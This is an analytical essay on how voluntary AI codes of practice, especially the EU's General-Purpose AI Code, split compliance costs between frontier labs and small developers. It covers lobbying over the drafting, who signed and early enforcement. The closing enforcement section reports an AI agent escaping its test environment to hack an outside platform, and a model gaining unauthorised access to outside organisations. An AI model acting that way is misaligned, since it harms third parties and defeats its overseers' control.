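# How voluntary AI codes of practice divide compliance burdens between frontier labs and smaller developers

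## Why optional rules cost firms different amounts

A voluntary code of practice is a written set of measures that a firm may follow or ignore. Governments now use such codes, along with pledges and guidance, to steer AI companies. In July 2025, the European Union published a code for makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. Six large companies signed an accord with the White House in 2026. Some American state laws also give weight to recognised safety frameworks.

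Signing an AI code of practice is voluntary, but the code is often tied to a legal duty, and signing changes how much it costs a firm to prove that it has met that duty. The change differs between a company with a hundred lawyers and a company with none. Critics therefore suspect that optional rules protect established firms. Defenders answer that a clear text spares small firms the cost of interpreting the law alone.

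### Who has to prove what

The instruments range roughly from bare promises to binding rules. The weakest is the pledge, a public promise with no legal duty, so the firm has nothing to prove to anyone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined the White House commitments of July 2023 and the pledges made at the Seoul AI summit. The laboratories had written the commitments themselves, defined the risks and chosen the tests, and they answered to no outside body for the results.

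A guidance document is a regulator's published reading of the law. It does not change the burden of proof, but it shows a firm what the regulator will argue. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind model makers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. But the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading, so a firm that departs from that reading needs to be confident it could win in court.

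A firm that signs a code of practice must still show that it obeys the law, but it can do so in a way the regulator has already accepted. The European Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories of the European code follow it. A firm that doesn't sign must make its own case, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing its measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information.

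A safe harbour goes further. A firm that proves it took certain stated steps is freed from the liability or penalty the safe harbour covers, even if things turned out badly. A presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the regulator, which must show that a firm following the given standard has still broken the law. In the European Union, this presumption applies to harmonised standards, which are technical standards whose references the Union has officially published, but not to codes. At the top is the binding rule, which gives the firm no choice in how to comply. The regulator need only show that the firm departed from it.

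The order is approximate. A safe harbour can protect a firm more fully than a presumption, because a regulator may rebut a presumption. An instrument can also move up the order as it gains force. The Commission can give a code "general validity" across the Union by a formal act, but a code may also gain force without one. Clifford Chance's *Making AI Transparency Work*, which discusses a separate draft European code on AI transparency, warns that supervisors may come to use a formally voluntary text as a benchmark for firms that never signed it.

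### Four kinds of firm

A frontier lab trains models at or near the highest level of capability and has large revenue or financial backing. Every other firm that trains, modifies or builds on AI models is a smaller developer, a group that includes three distinct kinds of business.

A mid-sized developer trains its own models on a smaller budget than a frontier lab. In Europe, both must provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The mid-sized developer has further duties on risk testing and security only if its model ranks among the most capable. Releasing a model as open source can remove some of the paperwork.

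A downstream modifier is a firm that further trains a model someone else made. The European Commission treats such a firm as a model maker only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. For models without systemic risk, the firm's duties then cover only the modification.

The last kind of firm builds applications on other companies' models. It is normally responsible for its product, and the supplier is responsible for the model. But if the supplier has clearly excluded the European market and the firm brings the model there inside a product, the firm takes on the model maker's duties.

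A code for model makers therefore imposes no direct costs on most application builders. They may pay higher prices because of it, but they may also benefit from better documentation, which they need to meet their own duties. The calculations below use a model maker as the small firm because such a code applies to it directly.

### The same bill on different revenues

A hypothetical compliance programme costs €1 million a year whatever the size of the firm, covering legal advice, staff to keep the documentation current and an outside evaluation. That is 0.01% of revenue for a frontier lab with revenue of €10 billion, and 10% for a model maker with €10 million. If each would otherwise earn a profit of 20% on revenue, the programme cuts the lab's profit from €2 billion to €1.999 billion and the smaller firm's from €2 million to €1 million.

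No real compliance programme has a wholly fixed cost, since a lab with thirty models has more to document than a firm with one, and regulators may expect more of it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) divides the cost of complying with the AI Act into the work of understanding the law and the work of building the required measures into a system. It repeats two estimates from earlier literature, as much as €400,000 for some systems and models and as much as 17% on top of development costs. How unequally a code burdens firms depends largely on how much of the cost is fixed. A flat €400,000 would take 4% of the small firm's revenue and 0.004% of the lab's, whereas a 17% surcharge would rise in proportion to what each spends on development.

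In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang measured the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance tasks across the wider economy. The share was highest for firms with around 500 employees, at about 47% above the smallest firms and 18% above the largest. The largest firms' share was therefore roughly 25% above the smallest firms'. If compliance costs were all fixed, the smallest firms would have had the highest share.

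The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* suggests that fixed costs, tiered rules and uneven enforcement may make the burden of regulation vary with firm size. Fixed costs explain why the burden is lower for the largest firms than for mid-sized ones. Exemptions and lighter enforcement presumably keep it low for the smallest firms.

The measure counts a firm's own staff but not outside lawyers and consultants. The researchers' Cato Institute brief, also titled *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, cites surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance spending in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. Those are averages for whole sectors, and a ten-person AI company with no lawyer on its staff probably spends a far larger share on outside advice. Wage data also exclude firms that never opened because of the rules.

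Still, the hump suggests that firms just above the exemptions may be worst off, and a growing model maker is likely to be among them. European lawmakers have recently extended some relief to this band. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines a "small mid-cap" as a firm that is too big to count as a small or medium-sized enterprise, employs fewer than 750 people, and has a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which reviews the evidence from privacy law, favours tiers with the heaviest duties on the largest firms, because uniform duties weigh more heavily on smaller firms relative to their size.

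### What vague duties do to behaviour

Legal duties often rest on words such as "reasonable" or "adequate", and a firm has to act before it knows how a court will read them. The standard analysis is Craswell and Calfee (1984), *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*. Calfee and Craswell (1985) formalised it in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showing that vagueness can push a firm towards too little care or too much.

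Let x be the amount of risk that a firm takes, for example by testing its product less. Risk brings the firm a benefit B(x) and costs other people L(x). The best level for society, x*, is the point where a little more risk would add as much harm as benefit. If the law drew its line exactly there and everyone knew it, firms would go up to the line and stop. Now suppose that the firm can only guess where the line is. Let F(x) be the probability that a court finds the firm in breach at risk level x, and suppose that a firm in breach pays for all the harm. The firm's expected gain is then

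B(x) − F(x)L(x).

At the socially best level x*, the gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*),

where the dashes mark rates of change. The first term is the temptation to do too little: the firm may escape liability, and then others bear the added harm. The second term pulls the other way, because each bit of extra care lowers the chance of having to pay anything at all. If the second term is larger, the firm overcomplies. Calfee and Craswell also found that the pull towards excess care vanishes when a firm in breach pays only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, since a narrow breach then costs next to nothing.

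In a hypothetical case, another week of testing costs a developer €10,000, and the fine for a breach is €500,000. If the week cuts the chance of a fine by five percentage points, it saves €25,000 in expected fines, so the developer pays for it even if the tests have no other use. If the duty is so vague that the week cuts the chance by only half a point, it saves €2,500, and the developer skips it even if it would have caught a serious fault.

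Calfee and Craswell assumed identical firms that care only about average outcomes, so their model alone doesn't show how a firm's size matters. But a firm with few lawyers and one product would probably bear the risk worse. Good legal advice narrows the range of interpretations a firm has to guard against, and an opinion on what "adequate" means costs about the same for a firm of any size, so legal uncertainty adds another fixed cost. A lab with several products can also pay a fine and keep operating, while a young company that has to withdraw its only model may have nothing left to sell.

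Penalties can add to the difference. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gave the maximum fine for model makers as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €300 million for the lab with €10 billion in revenue, or 3% of a year's revenue, and €15 million for the firm with €10 million, or 150%. Actual fines could be lower, and special caps for small firms would change these maximums wherever they apply.

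The owners of a limited company worth €5 million cannot lose much more than €5 million, so the last €10 million of a possible €15 million fine does not deter them. Some small firms will therefore gamble under a vague law, though others will be too cautious.

Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, give another reason why firms dislike vague rules even when they respond to them sensibly. A firm gains nothing extra by passing comfortably rather than narrowly, but where penalties rise with the size of the breach, it pays more for a bad failure than for a narrow one. Greater uncertainty makes both comfortable passes and bad failures more likely, but only the bad failures change what the firm pays. In their view, it is unsurprising that large, well-advised corporations accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. A big company's support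 for a strict code may therefore reflect only a wish for certainty.

### Raising rivals' costs

The uneven cost may also be strategic. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) described how a dominant firm can profit from an expense that falls on every firm, itself included, if it falls harder on competitors. Unlike selling below cost to drive rivals out, this doesn't require the dominant firm to lose money first. Nor do rivals have to leave the market, because higher costs make them produce less, which lets the dominant firm raise its price at once. Salop and Scheffman named product standards and government regulation among the possible means.

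Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. The strategy pays if, at the dominant firm's original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. How far the price rises depends on the extra cost that the fringe bears on each additional unit, and on how readily customers and fringe firms respond to price:

price rise = rise in fringe unit cost ÷ [1 + e / ((1 − s) × f)],

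where e is the price sensitivity (elasticity) of customer demand, f is that of the fringe's supply, and s is the dominant firm's market share. Take a share of 60%, a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 1. A rule that adds €10 to the fringe's unit cost then raises the price by about €4.44, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost goes up by less than that. If customers are more willing to walk away, with an elasticity of 2, the price rises by only €1.67. AI developers whose customers can easily switch to a free downloadable model would be closer to the second case.

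One reason AI codes fit this theory badly is that much of their cost is fixed, and a fixed cost does not make the next unit more expensive to supply. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, extends the theory to fixed costs, noting that the traditional version concentrated on variable ones. Salop and Scheffman did allow that a fixed cost could work in one way, by raising average cost enough to make some small firms leave and keep others from entering.

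A rival can also decline to sign. An optional code raises that rival's costs only if staying out has become more expensive, either because regulators measure outsiders against the code or because customers ask for a signature. The strategic explanation therefore holds only if the incumbent's advantage in drafting produces a cost gap and that gap extends to firms that never signed.

### When signing pays

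Compare a firm's expected costs on the two routes. If it signs, it pays for the code's measures and keeps some chance of a penalty. If it stays out, it pays to prove compliance in its own way and faces a different chance, usually a higher one. Signing is the cheaper route when

extra cost of following the code < drop in the probability of a penalty × size of the penalty.

A code's extra cost to a firm is what the firm spends complying with it minus what it would have spent without the code. The three invented cases below set penalties at the European maximum.

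| Firm | Extra cost of the code | Possible penalty | Drop in probability | Expected saving | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab, €10 billion revenue | €1 million | €300 million | 2 points | €6 million | Yes |
| Small model maker, €10 million revenue | €1 million | €15 million | 2 points | €0.3 million | No |
| The same small firm, if the code replaces €0.9 million of its own legal and technical work | €0.1 million | €15 million | 2 points | €0.3 million | Yes |

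At an extra cost of €1 million, the lab should sign if signing cuts its risk of a penalty by more than a third of a percentage point. The small firm needs a cut of nearly seven points. Revenue affects this decision indirectly, through the likely fine, the attention a firm attracts and the amount of compliance work it already does. A programme that costs 10% of revenue is still worth buying if it averts a larger expected loss, although the firm has to find the cash first.

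The documentation that firms already produce may partly explain which of them sign. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared how openly developers document 39 models. Signatories of the European code scored only slightly higher overall, 27.6 against 26.3, and almost all of the difference came from documents about use and deployment. Most of the signatories sell access to their models commercially and need usage policies and statements of intended use anyway. The non-signatories included more research laboratories and firms that adapt other companies' models. Commercial sellers would therefore bear part of the code's cost even if they didn't sign.

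The rule is a simplification. It leaves out that following the code may also reduce a fine under the European guidelines, and that signing may bring customers or oblige a firm to disclose things it would rather keep private. It also has no term for safety. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that makes its product just open enough to inspection to meet the visible requirement, then puts effort into reducing harm only as far as the threat of enforcement makes it worthwhile. In the paper's worked example, where customers cannot easily switch and there are no independent audits, the vendor's effort to reduce harm reaches 0.23, while the best level for society is 0.6.

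### The case that codes help small firms

The third row of the table illustrates the defenders' argument. If fifty small developers each paid €200,000 to find out what the same vague duty requires, together they would spend €10 million answering one question. A public code answers it once for all of them, and firms without a legal department gain the most. When the European code appeared, the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Calfee and Craswell's analysis gives this promise some support, since a firm that knows what a rule requires has less reason to do more than that.

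How much a small firm saves depends on how the code is drafted. A code can be perfectly clear and still be expensive to follow if it assumes a security team, a risk committee and a budget for outside evaluators. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, cautions that arguments for legal certainty are rarely neutral about who gains. However, a small firm can use a published code's templates and definitions without signing it, which gives the firm much of the clarity for free. Low sign-up among small firms is therefore weak evidence that a code has failed them.

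### Telling entrenchment from cost

None of this yet amounts to entrenchment, in which established firms gain a lasting market advantage because rules burden their rivals more. A small developer can lose half its profit to compliance without losing any customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) formalizes this distinction. A fixed cost that all suppliers share cancels out when one compares the options of firms already in the market, but it affects competition once it is large enough to change which firms take part. Costs that differ between suppliers can affect competition before they become that large.

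The most direct evidence would be small developers closing, selling themselves or withdrawing products at a higher rate than similar firms the rule doesn't cover. It is harder to study whether the rule deters new firms, because there is no record of companies that were never founded. Researchers can instead check whether the numbers of new firms, first model releases and early funding rounds decline where the rule applies.

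Market concentration shows whether one firm or several picked up a departing firm's customers. A common index of concentration adds up the squares of all market shares. Five firms with 20% each score 2,000. If one leaves and the other four divide its customers equally, the index rises to 2,500. If one of the four takes them all, it rises to 2,800.

AI markets could become more concentrated without any code, since chips, data and skilled staff are expensive. A rise in a concentration index after a code takes effect is therefore weak evidence that the code caused it, unless the researcher can compare firms just above and below a size threshold, or similar markets with and without the rule. The rise also has to last beyond the initial paperwork. Prices and profits help to show whether a dominant firm used the code to weaken its rivals or the effect was accidental. Salop and Scheffman's theory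 predicts that the dominant firm's price will rise by more than its average cost. If its profits fall along with everyone else's, it probably did not gain from the rule, though smaller rivals may still have left the market.

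## The European code of practice: who wrote it and what signing changes

The EU's AI Act sets out what model makers must achieve and mostly leaves the methods to them. For example, every maker of a general-purpose AI model needs a policy for complying with copyright law. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that stems from the most advanced capabilities. Article 56 of the Act called for a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025, to explain how firms could meet these duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out late, on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

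### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model makers, chose thirteen outside experts to write the code. One working group covered transparency and copyright. Three others covered models with systemic risk, and their chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Companies, academics, campaign groups and copyright holders could comment on the drafts. Euronews (2025) put the number of participants at about 1,000. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, put it at nearly 1,400 for the first round.

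*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2025) reports 427 written submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

The code's third draft, from March 2025, contained 18 commitments, two for all model makers and 16 only for makers of models with systemic risk. The final code, from July, has 12, including the two for everyone and 10 for models with systemic risk. The reduction therefore helped only makers of the most capable models, who are mostly frontier labs, while small developers whose models carry no systemic risk still had two commitments.

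Counting commitments also overstates the cut. Assessing risk throughout a model's life was a separate commitment in the third draft, but in the final text it is a measure under the commitment to adopt a safety framework. Marcelin and Apraxine counted 40 measures in the final version.

### What a signatory takes on

Only two chapters of the code apply to most small model makers. The transparency chapter includes a form for recording the information that the Act requires about a model. One of the copyright chapter's five measures requires signatories to make their web crawlers, the programs that collect training material, follow robots.txt. Website owners use this file to list pages that crawlers should not visit.

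The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk and requires most of the work. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out a cycle that a signatory completes before it releases such a model. The firm first writes a framework stating how much risk it will accept and which safeguards it will add as risk grows. It then lists the risks its model could pose, which always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The firm analyses each risk, tests the model and decides whether the result is acceptable. If it isn't, the firm adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It also reports its work to the AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework.

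Some requirements are specific enough to show what developers must pay for. Suitable testers have a relevant doctorate or comparable experience, such as three years' work in the field. Most tests need at least 20 working days. Qualified outsiders must usually run their own tests. For security, the drafters defined outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on one operation.

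None of this depends on how many customers a lab has. The cost of complying with the safety chapter therefore looks more like the flat cost in the earlier calculations than one that grows with the business, although a riskier model requires more detailed work.

### The charge that large firms shaped the code

In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. They reported that model makers attended dedicated workshops with the working group chairs. Fifteen of the organisations on the reported guest list, nearly half, were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon.

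About 350 other organisations had no access to those workshops. According to the groups' sources, the organisers had promised to circulate the minutes but never did. In the larger meetings, participants could not unmute themselves. They typed questions into an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Campaigners got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. One participant recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

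In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) also alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had held bilateral meetings and had exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, who works for the think tank The Future Society, were both arguing for a stricter code.

A third complaint concerned the consultants who supported the AI Office. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, and that another contractor, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had large technology companies among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could still be problematic. Insiders said the contractors organised meetings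 and summarised comments, which gave them some influence over what reached the drafters but no role in writing the code.

#### The replies

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, who drafted the code, gave their own account of the process in March, before the investigation appeared. They listed the provider workshops alongside the surveys, working groups and meetings with national governments and the European Parliament. They also said the AI Office had selected them for their expertise and independence, including their lack of financial interests.

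The Commission and the AI Office did not answer the campaign groups' questions before publication. By June the groups had taken their complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported their claim that the Commission had failed to respond. The Commission's website describes the code as the work of independent experts in a "multi-stakeholder process". That description is accurate, but it doesn't address a complaint about unequal access within the process.

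There is a reasonable case for the workshops, because drafters need to know whether the code's instructions to model makers are workable. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

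#### What the lobbying changed

Unequal access is well documented, because the drafters confirm that the workshops took place, but influence on the text is harder to establish. In the best example, Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the mandatory list of risks to the optional one, and it moved in the third draft. On copyright, a ban on infringing uses of a model became a promise of "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output.

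The Commission's turn towards deregulation and a letter opposing the code from the American government's mission to the EU added pressure in the same direction. The final text is less favourable to the companies on discrimination than the third draft might suggest. Discrimination isn't among the four risks that every signatory must assess, but non-discrimination is among the examples that a signatory must draw on when it compiles its own list of risks.

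A voluntary code gives large firms leverage that a binding rule doesn't. If the main labs refuse to sign, the code looks like a failure, so the Commission has a reason to keep them content. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials wanted to concede "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati likewise complained that some in the EU had made Big Tech signatures the measure of success. A ten-person company doesn't have this leverage, because few people would notice if it refused.

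But the companies used their influence to make the code weaker. That fits poorly with the theory that incumbents welcome rules to raise their rivals' costs, which would predict lobbying for requirements that only they could afford. A lighter safety chapter also helps the next company that tries to build a frontier model.

The lobbying could still hurt small firms that build products on other companies' models. If a model maker doesn't test for discrimination, these firms may have to do so, with less knowledge of how the model works. Civil society groups protested against this shift of responsibility during the drafting, and Corporate Europe Observatory described it as a long-standing aim of the large companies.

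### The complaint from small firms

The App Association (ACT), a trade group, welcomed parts of the third draft but argued that it left small and medium-sized firms "sidelined in practice". Its main example was a measure requiring model tests to match the quality of work in leading scientific journals or machine-learning conferences. A small firm without the money or expertise could do less, but it first had to notify the AI Office and agree on an alternative. The draft gave no example of an acceptable alternative, and the association pointed out that many small firms lack the legal staff to negotiate one.

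The measure applied only to models with systemic risk, and the drafters assumed there would be few of those. A firm building an app on somebody else's model would normally never encounter it. The association also asked for templates, although the third draft already included a documentation form for all model makers. The association's objection is stronger for a mid-sized developer approaching the frontier. A frontier lab could meet the standard, but the mid-sized firm would have to negotiate its own exemption, at a cost largely unrelated to its sales.

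The drafters had promised to consider a provider's size and allow simpler compliance for firms with fewer resources. The association accepted the principle but disputed whether the detailed measures followed it. In the final text, the drafters defined testing as rigorous if its results are accurate, hold outside the test setting and can be reproduced. They kept a general statement about simpler routes for small firms and an offer of help with outside evaluations.

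Small firms' access to the drafting depended on whether they made general-purpose models. Mistral AI and Silo AI, two European model developers, were among the companies involved in the provider workshops. Representatives of small businesses in general were among the 350 organisations outside the workshops. Most small AI firms don't make general-purpose models, so most of them were outside too.

### What signing changes

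Signing the code changes only how a firm proves that it has met the Act's duties. The regulator then mainly checks whether the firm follows the code. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm can opt out of a chapter, but it then can't use the code to prove compliance on that chapter's subject.

A firm that doesn't sign the code has to report its measures to the AI Office and is expected to justify them, for instance through a gap analysis. It may also face more requests for information and for access so that officials can test its model at any point in the model's life. The Commission's reason is that the AI Office will know less about how such a firm complies.

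The code also affects firms that reject it. A company that carries out a gap analysis has to study whichever of the 40 measures apply to its models, as a signatory would, and then defend the differences. This meets part of the condition for the raising-rivals'-costs theory, which requires staying out of an optional code to become more expensive. For a small developer with no systemic-risk model, the comparison covers only documentation and copyright. The burden would be heaviest for a mid-sized developer with one very capable model and few lawyers.

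Nemitz and Oueslati predict that American judges will treat a failure to implement the code as evidence of negligence when an AI system causes harm. If they are right, ignoring the code could weaken an American company's defense even in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with the EU.

Following the code may also reduce a fine. Depending on the circumstances, the Commission can treat commitments that a firm has carried out as a mitigating factor, but not a signature alone. If the reduction were 10% and the chance of a maximum fine were 2%, the expected saving would be €600,000 for the hypothetical lab whose maximum fine was €300 million, and €30,000 for the small firm whose maximum was €15 million.

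Signing commits a firm to little in the long run. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says a signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign an updated version. The Commission also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they could not implement everything immediately after signing. These terms make signing less risky, which probably matters most to firms that can't predict their compliance costs.

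#### No presumption of conformity

Firms are presumed to obey the law only if they follow harmonised standards, and the code is not one. The Commission's guidelines describe the code as a temporary tool until such standards exist, and Samwald and colleagues wrote in the code that adherence to it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

The difference would matter if, for example, a lab tested a model for 20 working days, as the code suggests, and the Commission decided that the tests had missed an obvious danger. Under a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to rebut the presumption that the lab had complied, whereas under the code the lab would still have to make its case, though it could cite its adherence as good evidence.

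Marcelin and Apraxine expected standards for these models "in a few years". Until then, the Commission could give the code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, which a committee of national experts could block by a qualified majority. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to adopt such an act if the big companies refused to sign. In September 2026, the Commission's website still described the code as voluntary.

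### Who decides what "best practice" means

The safety chapter repeatedly asks for "appropriate" measures. Its glossary defines these as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether they rely on best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Best practice is what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" at a given time as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice.

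On its face, the definition lets the leading labs set the standard for companies that come after them. If three frontier labs adopted a new test for dangerous biological knowledge, at €500,000 per model, and came to accept it as the best method, a fourth company preparing its first model of this kind would have to run the test, use something more advanced or justify doing less. The test would cost 1% of annual revenue for a newcomer earning €50 million and 0.005% for a lab earning €10 billion. The established labs could create this burden by improving their own procedures, without intending to exclude anyone.

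Several parts of the text limit this power. The newcomer is also a provider once it has a model with systemic risk, so its views on what is acceptable count too. The method must also be the best available, and common use alone doesn't prove that. The leaders also can't hold standards down by agreeing to avoid expensive tests, because signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to reach at least the state of the art, which a university or a small testing firm can advance without the labs' approval.

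The code also gives some protection to cheaper methods. Its drafters recognise in the opening principles that a provider may achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means, and that others should then consider adopting them. A newcomer with a €50,000 test that works as well as the €500,000 one could rely on this, but it would first have to show that the two are equivalent and keep a record of its reasons for the AI Office. Showing equivalence could be difficult if only the established labs have data from the older test.

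A less noticed rule may favour incumbents more directly. A signatory can skip independent outside testing and publishing a summary of its model report if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know the reference model well. The code treats this condition as met for a firm's own models, and for other models if the firm has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters.

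An established lab can compare a new model with one it released last year. A newcomer has no earlier model and rarely has enough access to a competitor's closed model to make the comparison. It might use a model with downloadable parameters instead, but only if it can learn enough about how the maker built and safeguarded that model. The exemption makes sense on safety grounds, since retesting a familiar system that is no more capable adds little. But it spares established labs work that new entrants will find harder to avoid.

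The leaders can thus raise the cost of entry for a new frontier developer, although they can't set the standard on their own. How much this matters depends on how the AI Office treats a newcomer that departs from the leaders' methods. The definition has no direct effect on the large majority of smaller developers, whose models carry no systemic risk.

### Who signed

Companies of very different sizes have signed. On 17 April 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and little-known firms such as Accexible and Lawise.

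By 9 September, the European Commission's list had shrunk to 21 names. Eight were no longer on it: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta was new. The Commission was already showing the shorter list on 1 August, the day before its enforcement powers began.

The six large American companies stayed, so their share of the list rose from 21% to 29%. The lists aren't enough to conclude that the code had become too expensive for small firms. The Commission names only signatories that agree to publicity, so a firm may disappear from the list and still follow the code. Several smaller developers remained, including Pleias and LINAGORA from France. The lists also don't show how many small model makers could have signed.

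Small firms' signatures are also weak evidence of what it costs to comply with the safety chapter. Most smaller signatories have no model with systemic risk, so in practice they have accepted only the documentation and copyright chapters. Their signatures suggest that at least some small developers can afford to comply with those two.

Another European code, which covers the labelling of AI-generated material, attracted far more smaller companies. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reported that about half of the code's participants were small or recently established. This is partly because the code is also open to businesses that only use AI, such as the airline Lufthansa.

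#### The firms that stayed out

Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused to sign the general-purpose code. In a confidential lobbying paper on the second draft, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, the company called it "regulatory overreach". Nemitz and Oueslati dated the refusal to February 2025, months before the text was final, and took this as a sign that the decision had little to do with the code's contents. Meta did sign the code on AI-generated content, so it does not object to every European code. A company of Meta's size can pay to demonstrate compliance on its own, so its refusal is weak evidence of what a smaller non-signatory would face.

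xAI, founded by Elon Musk, signed only the safety and security chapter. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The choice is striking because the safety chapter has ten of the code's twelve commitments and presumably costs the most to follow. The two chapters that xAI rejected are the ones that nearly every small model maker would have to weigh up. Objections to the code therefore don't necessarily follow its compliance costs, and copyright had been among the most contested subjects during the drafting.

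The major Chinese developers have not signed the code. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Wikipedia article, names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the non-signatories, and none of them appears on the Commission's lists. They still have to obey the Act when they place general-purpose models on the European market, and they would have to account for their compliance measures like any other non-signatory.

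#### The Signatory Taskforce

Signing also brings a seat on the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is meant to help the code be applied consistently. Most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Members discuss how to implement the commitments, may comment on guidance documents and can learn what the regulator expects. The AI Office must call a meeting at least once a year.

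CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, which covered monitoring models after release and how websites can refuse to let crawlers copy their content.

The Taskforce gives a small signatory early knowledge of how the regulator reads the rules, which it would otherwise have to buy. But a small company may struggle to use this opportunity because it may have to send its founder or nobody, while a frontier lab can send a specialist to every discussion. Non-signatories miss the meetings, although the AI Office still holds formal public consultations on its guidance and has committed to registering the Taskforce's meetings.

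The group also gives established labs another chance to influence the standard after the drafting. If its members agree on how to interpret a vague commitment, their interpretation could become the accepted practice the glossary refers to. However, the AI Office chairs the meetings and can disagree with the members.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as it confirmed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards or a recall, and impose fines. Detailed procedures followed on 10 August. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* covers how providers must give access to their models and how they can respond to preliminary findings.

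The first known cases involve two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into both companies. That summer, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

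Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026) recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters relayed the story. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests for information and were assessing the replies.

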